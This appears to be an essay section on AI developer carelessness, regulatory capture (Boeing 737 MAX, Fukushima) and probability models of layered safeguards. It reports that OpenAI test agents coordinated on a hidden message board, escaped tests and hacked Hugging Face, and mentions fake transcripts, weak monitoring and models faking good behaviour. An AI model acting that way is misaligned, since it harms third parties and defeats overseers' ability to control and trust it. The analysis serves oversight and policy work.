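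OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it does not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a joint letter, the three say that current staff are afraid to speak up and that the dismissals may become an excuse to restrict outside auditors. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, it dismissed them so abruptly, and explained so little, that a colleague could easily conclude that raising concerns is dangerous. The *Carl Vinson*'s officers publicly commended the seaman who reported his lost tool so that nobody on the ship would think it was dangerous to report a mistake.

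David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument from an essay in *The Atlantic*. He says OpenAI's practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and he thinks those failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson objects to a deliberate policy of trial and error, which Wildavsky would have defended in principle. Robinson and OpenAI disagree about whether the errors are still small enough to learn from safely.

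Robinson and the three dismissed employees had worked on safety at OpenAI. Their accounts, like the emails about monitoring, suggest that some people inside the company were concerned about safety but had trouble influencing decisions. Resignations and dismissals are easy to overinterpret, though, because people who leave in anger are more likely to write essays than people who stay and think the company is doing well.

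### Evidence that developers do take care

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the evidence, and told the public a day later. It had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, was investigating it and had found an OpenAI address in its own records. The German wiki case is probably a better guide to what OpenAI discloses when nobody else knows, and in that case the company said nothing until Reuters had the story. But OpenAI told the software's manufacturer about the first flaw on July 6, before anyone outside had complained.

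OpenAI was more open about what followed. On July 24 it told Fortune (2026) that it would review the incident with outside advisers and publish the results, and it did so within five weeks. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff. The two groups' 91-page analysis was much more alarming than OpenAI's own 37-page one. METR said that this access "sets an excellent precedent" for investigating misalignment. A company concerned only with its reputation would probably not have supplied the material for METR's findings about fake transcripts.

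Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices, and according to WIRED it paused some training and reexamined its internal safety culture. Delays are better evidence of care than statements, because a company that delays loses money and time to its rivals. But they are not conclusive, since an amoral calculator would also slow down after a public disaster, with state attorneys general asking for documents. One could tell care from calculation by watching whether OpenAI still accepts such delays once public attention has moved on.

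Anthropic has also let outsiders check its work. METR reviewed the company's risk report in October 2026, and its best guess was that the risk had been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

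This is a mixed result for Anthropic. It published a risk assessment, submitted it to critics and showed them unflattering examples, as a diligent developer would. But if its models are safe now mainly because of what they cannot yet do, they will become less safe as they improve, and METR doubts that the company would notice in time. Anthropic would then need to have better methods ready before its next large jump in capability, or be willing to wait for them.

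Attempts to grade the whole industry have been unflattering. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very capable systems under control. The graders work mainly from published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the index measures policy and openness better than daily practice.

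### Learning from evidence or following rivals

Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether a company's changes to its safety framework follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or moves by competitors, which would indicate drift.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework does badly on this test. Under a new provision, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Those conditions make the provision more defensible, but a competitor's conduct still triggers it.

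Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy is harder to classify. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that unilateral promise, arguing in part that stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued. It also said that the science of testing models was less clear-cut than it had hoped, which is safety information of a kind. The same revision introduced regular risk reports, including the one METR later criticized. A reader could see the changes as a gradual weakening of Anthropic's commitments or as a response to what it had learned.

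A competitor's release can sometimes be a legitimate reason to change a policy, because it alters how much difference one company's restraint makes, but this argument is often weaker than it sounds. Suppose ten companies each run an independent 3% risk of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 26.3%. If one company holds back and the other nine go ahead, it falls to about 24.0%. That reduction of 2.3 percentage points is more than three-quarters of the 3 points the company's restraint would remove if nobody else were building anything. Restraint would be pointless only if the catastrophe were nearly certain anyway, or if the company's absence made its rivals more dangerous. Anthropic's defenders usually mean something like the second, that a cautious company that falls behind loses its influence over the others. That could be true, but it is a claim about politics and markets that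 safety tests cannot confirm.

The test also misses cases in which a framework stays the same but the company's interpretation of it changes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had put the model in its "high" category for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Both sides may be reading the framework honestly, but OpenAI chose the less demanding reading for itself. The danger at issue, a skilled hacking model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, materialized in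 July.

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face attack are the clearest example of a developer changing its policy in response to safety information. No rival's actions explain the new sandboxes, the wider monitoring or the rule about pausing, all of which make the company's tests slower or more expensive. But the changes came late, since the message board sighted in May and the June alert were also safety information. After the July 5 takeover, OpenAI patched the software within a day and restarted the tests the day after that, but it wrote no new rule about when to stop until its agents had broken into another company.

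## Whether regulators and outside evaluators correct carelessness

Many arguments about AI risk depend on someone outside a company forcing changes like OpenAI's before an accident does. Critch and Russell look to outside intervention, and Narayanan and Kapoor to customers and regulators. Other dangerous industries have had outside overseers for decades, and some approved things that later killed people.

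### How capture works

Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), use the term only when industry influence has produced a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, neither lobbying for a good rule nor a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence counts as capture.

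In the classic version of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Later researchers added cases in which companies obtain weak rules or lax enforcement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that the process need not be corrupt.

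Companies usually outspend the public on lobbying and campaign donations because each company has more at stake than any citizen. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and save 330 million Americans an average of $20 each. The public would gain $6.6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company could justify spending heavily to stop it, while few citizens would attend a hearing to save $20. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

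People also move between regulators and companies. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to anger it. But an agency that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to find people who understand the technology.

Regulators depend on companies for information too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and ask for help, which comes mostly from the dominant companies. It warns that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may instead expose the public to regulatory capture. The problem is worst where technology changes quickly and a few rich companies know the most about it, as in AI.

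A shared outlook is the hardest channel to detect. Officials who have worked with the same engineers for years may come to trust their judgment and share their sense of which worries are reasonable. These officials can sincerely believe they are protecting the public, as NASA's managers did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had certified the model as safe in March 2017. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames Boeing's engineering and management, and also "regulatory capture" at the FAA.

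The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force a plane that was flying normally toward the ground, and do it again after the pilots corrected it. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times.

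The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid these employees, called authorized representatives, while they acted on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Several authorized representatives had information about MCAS that the FAA needed.

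| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives learned of this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a reaction within four seconds |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
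| March 2016 | Program leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | The representative did not pass the concerns on |
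| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes | A representative accepted a plan to fix it in 2020, and Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the first crash |

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

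Delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing employees to report bad news about their own company's product. Some of this information did not reach even Boeing's chief project engineer, who told the committee that he approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly.

Several career FAA officials also told the committee about cases in which managers had overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. The case in the committee's summary concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. Such cases are good evidence that the agency deferred to Boeing, but they do not explain the MAX crashes, because the FAA's engineers knew too little about the final version of MCAS to object to it. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns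 would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues stayed silent.

Some of what went wrong was legal. Boeing did not have to share its simulator results, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. In delegation's defense, the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer, so it does not seem to be enough on its own to cause a disaster. But that safety record was also part of the reason people trusted the system without checking it.

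The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to defend. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash. Regulators in China, the European Union, Canada and elsewhere, which had no decades-long partnership with Boeing to protect, had already done so.

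### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A tsunami roughly 14 to 15 meters high then flooded the site and most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. (The US agency that oversaw the Deepwater Horizon had a similar conflict of interest because it collected revenue from the drilling it regulated.) Retired ministry officials often took jobs at the power companies, a common practice in Japan known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven".

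Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, and its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's finding that the relationship between the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture.

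The commission's 2012 report traces the warnings back years. In 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami could strike anywhere along that stretch of coast. TEPCO had prepared for waves of 5.7 meters, and the ground under the damaged reactors was only 10 meters above sea level. By 2006, both TEPCO and NISA knew that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not acted, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated from the 2002 assessment that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. Executives asked a professional society to study the method further and did not build new defenses. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-meter figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

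The regulators had earlier relied on the companies even to justify a safety decision. In the early 1990s, a government safety body decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the power companies to write the justification.

The decision to wait for more research can look like honest error, because experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment. Japanese courts have also disagreed. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, but in 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the judgment because it found that the assessment had not given them enough reason to expect such a wave.

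But a regulator could have acted on the 15.7-meter estimate without believing it. A seawall would have taken years and a lot of money, while raising or waterproofing some backup equipment would have cost far less. One air-cooled generator that stood higher up survived the flood and kept two other reactors at the plant safe. In Hand's terms, the burden of protecting backup equipment was small enough to justify doing it even if such a tsunami seemed very unlikely.

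Japan abolished its nuclear regulator, NISA, in 2012 and created a new one outside the economics ministry. A country can therefore undo regulatory capture, although Japan did so only after the Fukushima meltdowns.

### Investigators who do not regulate

US aviation also has one of the most successful outside overseers in any industry, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not certify aircraft or write the rules. Barkett and colleagues recommend it as a model for AI oversight because it is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

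The separation matters because an agency that investigates an accident it might have prevented has a reason to find it unavoidable. The NTSB can criticize a certification decision without criticizing itself. In September 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, it published recommendations about the assumptions behind the plane's safety assessment, including how well pilots would cope with several alarms at once.

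However, it can only recommend changes, and it relies on manufacturers' engineers for some of its technical knowledge. More importantly, it usually starts work after people have died. This has worked well in aviation because a crash kills at most a few hundred people and the lessons protect everyone who flies afterward. The same approach would help much less with a technology whose first serious accident might be too destructive to recover from.

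AI would benefit now from an accident investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, because it has already had accidents that people survived. After the July 2026 break-in, METR and Redwood Research did the closest thing to such an investigation, but at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. OpenAI let them examine only the week of July 7 to 13. Even so, according to Forlini's report in Fortune, they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the improvised board, and about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

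The dates OpenAI chose left out all the earlier warnings and the slow response on July 19. Under similar limits, an investigator of the Challenger accident could have examined the flight but not the teleconference the night before. OpenAI's own report covers the longer period, so readers have to rely on the company's account of the events that bear most on its negligence. That report omits the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about them.

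The limit may have been practical, since the agents did most of the damage that week and their transcripts alone were a large job. OpenAI also did not have to invite anyone. But an evaluator that needs an invitation next time has a reason to soften its criticism, even if METR's findings were not flattering this time. OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons that remain in dispute.

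### What outside auditors would need

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to make this kind of access routine. They argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. They want independent auditors to see private material, including the insides of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff, and to publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. More public disclosure would not be enough, in their view, because some details should stay confidential and only experts can interpret many of the others.

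They define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and assess the company as a whole. Only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, so even the audits they recommend for the leading companies might miss it. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

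That limitation may matter less for carelessness than for fraud. A negligent company has not looked for the danger, and a drifting one has explained it away, so neither is necessarily hiding anything. A competent auditor with access to OpenAI's alert records in June might have asked why the run was continuing. The audits would also cover models that companies use only internally, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. An audit limited to finished products would have missed the prototype mainly responsible for July's attack.

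Brundage and colleagues also note that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so they want automatic monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or serious incident. A favorable audit in April 2026 would not have covered the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May.

Auditors can also fail as the FAA did, especially when the company under audit pays them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one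 Congress created after Enron, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a larger market for audits. They also know better than most people what developers refuse to show them. They say developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, and what happened in July fits that account.

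### Industry influence on AI policy

To study regulatory capture by AI companies, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States. The experts worked in government, research and civil society, and none worked for a company that develops general AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

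The experts most often named agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. This means that companies influence which questions lawmakers ask, for example by warning that regulation would hand victory to China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence on academics in 10, and control of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned status, and one said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Only four thought that donations and gifts were already important.

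Most of the experts did not think capture had happened in the United States, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The majority feared it would lead to weak rules or none. One suggested that large companies may support regulation that turns their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. The California and New York laws on safety frameworks, for example, adopted a practice that companies had started voluntarily. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this would be capture only if the companies' influence had made the law worse for the public.

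The study shows which channels worry informed people, but not how much any of them matters. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, the table may have prompted some of the answers, and there were almost no AI rules in force that companies could have influenced. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are harsher, calling the companies' influence a threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles published around major AI events and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, found 27 known patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This is evidence that companies use these methods, but news articles about such events are a poor guide to how often the methods change a law.

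### Europe's powers and Anthropic's bill

The European Commission now has the strongest formal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, according to a Next Web report that month, it has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether these penalties would deter an amoral calculator depends on how likely they are. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is considering skipping a safeguard that costs €50 million. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €30 million, and the company skips the safeguard. If it also sees a 1% chance of losing a year of European sales worth €4 billion, the expected cost rises to €70 million, and the safeguard becomes worth buying. The power to close a market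 may therefore matter more than the fines, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think EU law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Commission can act against a finished product but not against a dangerous prototype that its developer never plans to release.

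The Commission has one advantage that the FAA lacked with Boeing, because the companies it is about to investigate are not European champions, but it is not immune to capture. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Two of their interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former high-level French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

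In the United States, Congress is still deciding how much power the government should have over frontier models, and developers are helping to draft the proposals. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license. It would let the government block a model only after proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic called the provision on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

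If regulators had to prove imminent catastrophe before acting, they could not have made most of the interventions that might have helped in the cases above. Before the first MAX crash, the FAA could not have proved that MCAS was about to kill anyone, because the most worrying test results were in Boeing's files. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, its own responders did not fully understand what the agents were doing, and a government lawyer would have known less. If evaluators were unlicensed, a developer could also choose an undemanding one, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent.

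There are reasonable arguments for a high threshold. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from officials with political motives, and an agency that can stop any model on suspicion could do a lot of damage. A company might also propose a modest bill because it thinks nothing stronger will pass. Still, the company would be subject to the law it was drafting, and it circulated the text confidentially, so the public learned its contents only through a leak.

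### The charge that strict rules are the real capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of almost the opposite offense. In October 2025, he wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and harming start-ups. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he also called Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's November proposal to slow frontier development "regulatory capture."

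This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and its arithmetic is sound. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that lawyers, universities, the healthcare industry and others whose incomes AI threatens might capture a central regulator, just as AI companies might. They could press it to hold the technology back for their own benefit and describe this as safety.

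Legislators can avoid much of the harm to start-ups by applying strict rules only to the most expensive models. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that worries about regulatory barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", since few newcomers could afford one anyway. Only three interviewees mentioned the use of AI rules to affect competition, and another of the three doubted that companies were trying to do it at the time. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when AI companies had much less revenue to protect.

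A company's self-interest does not make a rule bad. An audit requirement that prevented a catastrophe and also helped Anthropic would not count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because these often come from companies that would gain from having no rules. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the administration, so anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because of who benefits should also discount Sacks's.

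The leaked bill fits poorly with Sacks's theory. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would probably ask for demanding rules, but Anthropic's draft was less demanding than the main alternative. The bill fits better with what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, that developers will accept regulation but make sure it is mild. The two charges can both be true, though, if a law requires enough paperwork to burden a small company but does too little to restrain a large one.

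Regulators were too lenient in the Boeing and Fukushima cases. That is some reason to worry more about weak safety rules than strict ones, but accident reports are a biased sample for this purpose. Excessive leniency can lead to a crash that a commission investigates for 18 months, whereas no commission investigates the medicine that a strict rule may have delayed or the company it may have kept someone from founding.

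## How risk estimates change when carelessness is modeled

A probability model can show which assumptions most affect a risk estimate. Neither a model nor case studies of accidents can show how much carelessness actually adds to the risk. The model here is about Tarn, the hypothetical developer, and all its numbers are illustrative.

### Four safeguards with one weakness in common

Tarn has four safeguards against a dangerous model: tests before release, a sandbox, automatic monitoring, and staff who can shut the model down. Each fails 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if all four fail at the same launch. If the failures are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance of a disaster at each launch is

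0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Many AI companies hope for something like this when they rely on several imperfect methods at once, a strategy called defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it depends on independence. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion if they were independent. If they always failed on the same occasions, they would all fail 10% of the time, and nine of the ten would be useless.

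Now suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that Tarn is careless. A careless Tarn hurries the tests, leaves gaps in the sandbox, ignores alerts and never trains anyone to shut the model down, so each safeguard fails 60% of the time. All four then fail in 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of launches. Averaging over the careful and careless possibilities gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1296 ≈ 0.013.

The risk is now about 1.3%, 130 times higher than before. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that Tarn is careless, although the outsider thinks this is unlikely.

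Engineers call this common-cause failure, where several safeguards fail together because one underlying fault weakens them all. Here the fault is in Tarn's management. The average safeguard's failure rate has risen only from 10% to 15%. An analyst who knew only that average, and raised it to the fourth power, would get a risk of about 1 in 2,000. The true risk is 26 times higher because the failures tend to happen together.

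Adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk tenfold if Tarn is careful, but it would cut the overall risk by only 40%. Halving the chance of carelessness would reduce it slightly more. Handing one of the four existing safeguards to an outside body, so that it fails only 10% of the time however Tarn behaves, would be better still, lowering the overall risk from 1.3% to about 0.2%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a safety method is especially valuable if it fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

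The factor of 130 is sensitive to the assumptions, mainly because the model multiplies the careless failure rate by itself four times.

| Chance that Tarn is careless | Failure rate of each safeguard if it is | Chance of disaster per launch | Compared with a Tarn known to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1.3% | 130 times higher |
| 1% | 60% | 0.14% | 14 times higher |
| 10% | 30% | 0.09% | 9 times higher |
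| 10% | 90% | 6.6% | 660 times higher |

### When the problem may be too hard anyway

So far the model assumes that care is nearly always enough. Let h be the chance that the problem defeats even careful developers, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and let r be the chance of disaster if it does not. The total risk is then

h + (1 − h) × r.

| Chance that care is not enough (h) | Risk if Tarn is certainly careful | Risk with a 10% chance of carelessness |
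|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Accounting for carelessness more than doubles the risk estimate of someone who puts h at 1%, but barely changes the estimate of someone who puts h at 50%. People who think the problem is tractable therefore have the most reason to account for carelessness.

The contrast is smaller in percentage points. Eliminating carelessness would lower the risk by about 1.3 points when h is 1% and by about 0.65 points when h is 50%, so the pessimist should value it about half as much as the optimist does.

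Pessimists may have another reason to care about carelessness, because the formula assumes that a careful developer launches even when it faces a problem it can't solve, whereas a diligent one would stop. Suppose h is 50%, and a careful Tarn recognizes an unsolvable problem half the time and does not launch, while a careless Tarn always launches. The risk is then 25.0% if Tarn is certainly careful. A 10% chance of carelessness raises it to 28.2%, an increase nearly five times as large as before. Stopping reduces the risk this much only if nobody else launches instead, which Yudkowsky doubts.

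A hidden technical weakness shared by all four safeguards would have the same effect in the model as h. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI to write, defend and test software, gives reasons to expect such weaknesses. It describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used five AI coding agents, running 23 different models, to produce 48 versions of the same program, many of which failed in the same ways. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

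A developer that uses similar AI systems to build, test and monitor its models may have less protection than it thinks, however careful it is, because those systems may share blind spots. If there is a 1% chance of a blind spot that defeats all four safeguards, Tarn's risk when it is careful is about 1.0% instead of 0.01%. Carelessness then makes the risk a little more than twice as high, instead of 130 times as high. The 130-fold increase requires a careful developer's safeguards to be almost perfectly independent, and nobody has shown that AI safeguards are.

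Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by checking seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety. The cheap methods, such as training a model on human ratings, still work under that condition but have almost all the other weaknesses in common. For example, they may all fail if a model learns early to fake good behavior. Two expensive methods have the fewest weaknesses, but companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for them. A careless developer would therefore tend to keep the methods that could fail together. Dung and Mai based their analysis on reasoning about each method rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory.

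### Five developers

If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each launches one model with Tarn's safeguards and h is zero, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6.4%.

Rival developers hire from the same pool of people and face the same competition, so their carelessness is probably not independent. In the extreme case, either all five are careless or none is. The chance that at least one is careless then falls from 41% to 10%, but if they are careless, all five launch at once and the chance of a disaster is about 50%, which makes the overall risk 5.0%. A common cause makes one company's safeguards much less effective, but it slightly reduces the danger from a group of companies, because one disaster is enough and each additional careless company adds less risk than the one before.

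### What a clean record proves

Suppose Tarn has made ten launches without a disaster. An outsider could imagine 1,000 companies like Tarn, of which 100 are careless and 900 are careful. A careless company gets through ten launches about 25% of the time, so around 25 of the careless ones have a clean record, along with 899 of the careful ones. The chance that Tarn is careless therefore drops from 10% to 25 in 924, or about 2.7%.

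A clean record over ten launches is evidence of care, but the eleventh launch still carries a risk of about 0.36%, 36 times the careful figure. That evidence also depends on the assumption that all ten launches were equally dangerous. A record built with weaker models shows very little about the risk from a much more capable one. Suppose the first ten models were so weak that, even when every safeguard failed, they would cause a disaster only once in 100 times. Nearly every careless company would then have a clean record too, and the outsider's suspicion would fall only from 10% to 9.9%.

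A near miss can be more informative than the absence of a disaster. Suppose that on Tarn's eleventh launch two safeguards fail and the other two hold. That would happen on about 35% of launches at a careless company and about 5% at a careful one. The outsider's estimate of the probability that Tarn is careless should rise from 2.7% to about 16%, which is higher than it was before the ten safe launches. Someone who counted the eleventh launch as another success would mistakenly lower the estimate.

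The calculation also treats Tarn as permanently careful or permanently careless, while Vaughan's research is about organizations that change. If Tarn starts out careful, with each safeguard failing 10% of the time, and relaxes after every safe launch so that the failure rate rises by five percentage points, it has a 77% chance of getting through ten launches without a disaster. Each safe launch lengthens its clean record but makes the next launch more dangerous. By the eleventh, each safeguard fails 60% of the time and the chance of a disaster is 13%.

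### What managers and engineers expected of the space shuttle

NASA's shuttle program is a rare case where we can compare an organization's estimates of its own risk with what happened. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

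His own estimate started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought a mature rocket might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle needed two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

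Estimates of the failure rate of the shuttle's main engines varied similarly. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012), the five orbiters flew 135 missions, and two of these, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been around one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right.

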